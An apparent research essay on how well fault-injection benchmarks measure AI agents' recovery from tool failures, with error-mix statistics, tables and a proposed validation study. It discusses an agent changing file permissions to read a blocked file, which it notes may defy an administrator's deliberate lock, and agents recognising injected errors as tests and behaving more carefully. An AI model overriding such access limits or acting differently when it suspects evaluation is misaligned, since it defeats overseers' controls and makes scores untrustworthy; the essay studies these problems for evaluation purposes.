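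The four fault types that make up most of Princeton's test (timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors) account for only 53% of the failures in the log. Another 39% were refusals, missing resources and invalid arguments, which repeating the same call will rarely fix. Princeton's near-perfect scores therefore cover only the easier half of the failures these agents met.

The log has its own biases. Test accounts may lack permissions that a real user would have, and the count misses silent faults because it starts from visible errors. It also groups errors by their wording, which doesn't reveal the cause. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that a failed call can come from an agent's bad argument, an API outage, or a malformed response that nothing on the agent's side checked. An injected fault has only the cause the evaluator gave it.

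In the bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected, 91.3% of failures were permanent. This suggests an even harsher mix, though the reports are biased towards lasting faults. Neither source is a log of agents in everyday use, so the true mix remains uncertain.

Dong and colleagues' injector picks each of the eight error types equally often, rather than at the rates they had measured, so that a model in training sees enough of the rare ones. That makes sense for training, but an average score over such a mix would not estimate how well an agent does in use.

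### Errors that the agent can repair

A made-up error message can also rule out repairs that a real failure would allow. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the real operating system blocks access to a file, so an agent with the right command could change the file's permissions and read it.

The main experiment blocked this command. When the researchers allowed it on the same 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0% to 4.2%. Blocking the command made the refusal final and hid most of the difference between the two agents.

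Whether changing the permissions is good recovery depends on who set them and why. If an administrator had locked the file on purpose, the agent should have reported the refusal instead. An agent scored only on whether its answer is right would get credit either way.

### Failures without a failed call

Fault lists assume that a particular call goes wrong. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example in which every booking call works. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. The total exceeds the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

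They list eight such anomalies. Two of them, a duplicated change and a missing one, are the double charge and the lost payment in the Lisbon example. Most fault lists leave out the other six:

| Anomaly | How it could happen in the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|
| Orphaned compensation | After a timeout, the agent refunds a charge without checking that it went through |
| Residue | Ana Reis calls off the trip, but a non-refundable ticket remains |
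| Premature effect | The agent tells the hotel when she will arrive, and the booking then falls through |
| Contaminated effect | The agent orders a taxi to meet a flight that it held and later released |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same reservation, and the result depends on which goes last |
| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws a confirmation, but she has already cancelled her train |

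Trofimov and Novikov derived the list by reasoning and did not measure how often each anomaly occurs. A benchmark could still test for most of them. To test for the fourth, the evaluator would let every call succeed, make the first flight unsuitable after the agent has ordered the taxi, and check whether the agent changes the taxi booking as well as the flight.

Real tools also give agents less help with recovery than a benchmark's tools might. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world. Trofimov and Novikov read the labels of 98,291 tools on 4,838 public servers. A quarter of the tools had no labels, and the share rises to 47.2% without one publisher that supplied almost half of the tools. Even a full set of labels doesn't include instructions for checking whether a change happened or undoing it. If a benchmark gives every tool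 a reliable status check, its scores may overstate what the same agent can do with real tools.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, treats a silent failure as a property of the whole chain from the agent through the wrapper and API to the tool. An injector that alters one response tests only one part of that chain.

### Can an agent learn the score without the skill?

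A recovery score can rise even when task success doesn't, so reporting only the recovery score can be misleading. Sigdel and Baral tested fixed programs on 1,000 tasks in ToolMisuseBench. Adding a simple repair script raised the recovery rate from 0 to about 50% on timeouts and on changed schemas, but task success barely changed, going from 49.9% to 50.2% on timeouts and from 50.3% to 49.7% on changed schemas. Across all tasks, recovery rose from 0 to 25% while success stayed at 25%.

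Training on injected errors can raise the score much further. PALADIN, a training method from 2025, raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Agents trained this way may have learned to recover from failures in general, or they may have become familiar with the kinds of error in the test. Only a test on other kinds of fault can show which, and keeping the wording of the test's errors private only partly achieves this.

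Dong and colleagues ran such a test. They trained Qwen3-8B in 557 generated tool environments with injected errors, then tested it on AgentNoiseBench, which wasn't used in training. The table also includes EnvScaler, a model also built on Qwen3-8B, but by a method that doesn't centre on tool failures. "Kept" is the score with tool noise divided by the score without it.

| Model | τ²-bench: clean | Tool noise | Kept | VitaBench: clean | Tool noise | Kept |
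|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 14.1 | 54% | 11.4 | 3.3 | 29% |
| EnvScaler | 37.9 | 20.8 | 55% | 15.8 | 5.0 | 32% |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1 | 38.4 | 62% | 17.5 | 9.4 | 54% |

On τ²-bench, most of Agent-Reflex's gain under noise comes from being a better agent in general. If it had kept only 54% of its clean score, as Qwen3-8B did, it would still have scored about 33 with tool noise. The remaining 5 points look like better recovery. On VitaBench, which covers deliveries, shops and travel, better recovery appears to account for about 4 of the 6 points gained. These shares are approximate because the noisy scores use a stricter rule, under which a run fails if the disturbance ever throws the agent off course.

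EnvScaler improved on clean tasks but kept hardly more of its score than the original model, so general training alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The errors injected in Agent-Reflex's training were all visible, yet its advantage was clearest on misleading and incomplete data. This is good evidence that training on faults can teach something that carries over to other kinds of fault. But the training also included corrections from simulated users, and the method distilled lessons from failed runs, so the gain can't be credited to the injected errors alone.

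AgentNoiseBench's disturbances are also artificial, so the experiment shows that a gain carried over from one injector to another but provides no direct evidence about real failures. Gains don't always carry over even between injectors. The error messages that Woo and colleagues redesigned helped on ToolMaze but made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

### Do agents recognise injected errors as tests?

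The recovery experiments described so far provide no direct evidence on whether these scores predict behaviour with real failures. They measure what agents do after a fault, but not whether the agents suspected that someone had planted it. If suspicion makes an agent more careful than usual, its score will overstate how well it recovers from real failures.

A model can sometimes tell that an error was injected. The wording may be too tidy, or one tool may report that a service is down while another tool on the same service works normally. A tag such as MCP-Injector's would also reveal the injection if the tag reached the model.

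An evaluator could test whether a model recognises injected errors by collecting real errors from live servers and pairing each with an injected error of the same kind. The model would read both transcripts in each pair and pick the artificial one. With 200 pairs, a model that was only guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%.

A model can spot a fake error and still respond to it normally, so a higher score would not by itself prove that the benchmark is biased. To test for bias, the evaluator would need to rerun the tasks without the giveaway details and see whether recovery changes.

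### What would a validation study need?

The study would score a set of agents on injected faults, then run the same agents on real tasks with the same model versions, prompts, tools and retry settings. It should assign the real tasks at random and run all the agents over the same period.

The researchers would log every tool result, note the type of each error and whether it cleared, and check outcomes in the services' own records. The log wouldn't mark silent faults, so to find them the researchers could compare a random sample of tool results with the original source, such as the airline's own fare page.

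The benchmark's score also has to reflect the errors that really occurred:

predicted recovery = Σ (share of real errors of type f × recovery rate on injected errors of type f)

In an invented example, Agent X recovers from 90% of errors that clear and 40% of those that don't, while Agent Y recovers from 70% and 55%. If 53% of errors clear, which is roughly consistent with the log from Dong and colleagues, X leads by 66.5% to 63.0%. If only 9% clear, as in the bug reports, Y leads by 56.4% to 44.5%. Testing with the wrong mix of errors can therefore put the wrong agent first, even when every separate score is accurate.

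If the weighted predictions are still inaccurate, the injected errors probably differ from real ones in some other way. If they are accurate, the researchers should check that they predict better than the completion rate, which an ordinary benchmark already provides.

The number of agents matters as much as the number of errors. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation between predicted and actual recovery has to exceed about 0.67 with nine agents, as in ToolMaze, or 0.44 with 20, as in MCP-Atlas. Each agent would also need about 385 independent errors to measure its recovery rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and more in practice because a single outage causes many related errors.

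An easier first step would be to use runs like those in MCP-Atlas. For each of the 20 models, researchers could find the runs in which a live server returned an error and calculate the share that still succeeded. They could then compare this recovery rate on real errors with the model's score on injected errors.
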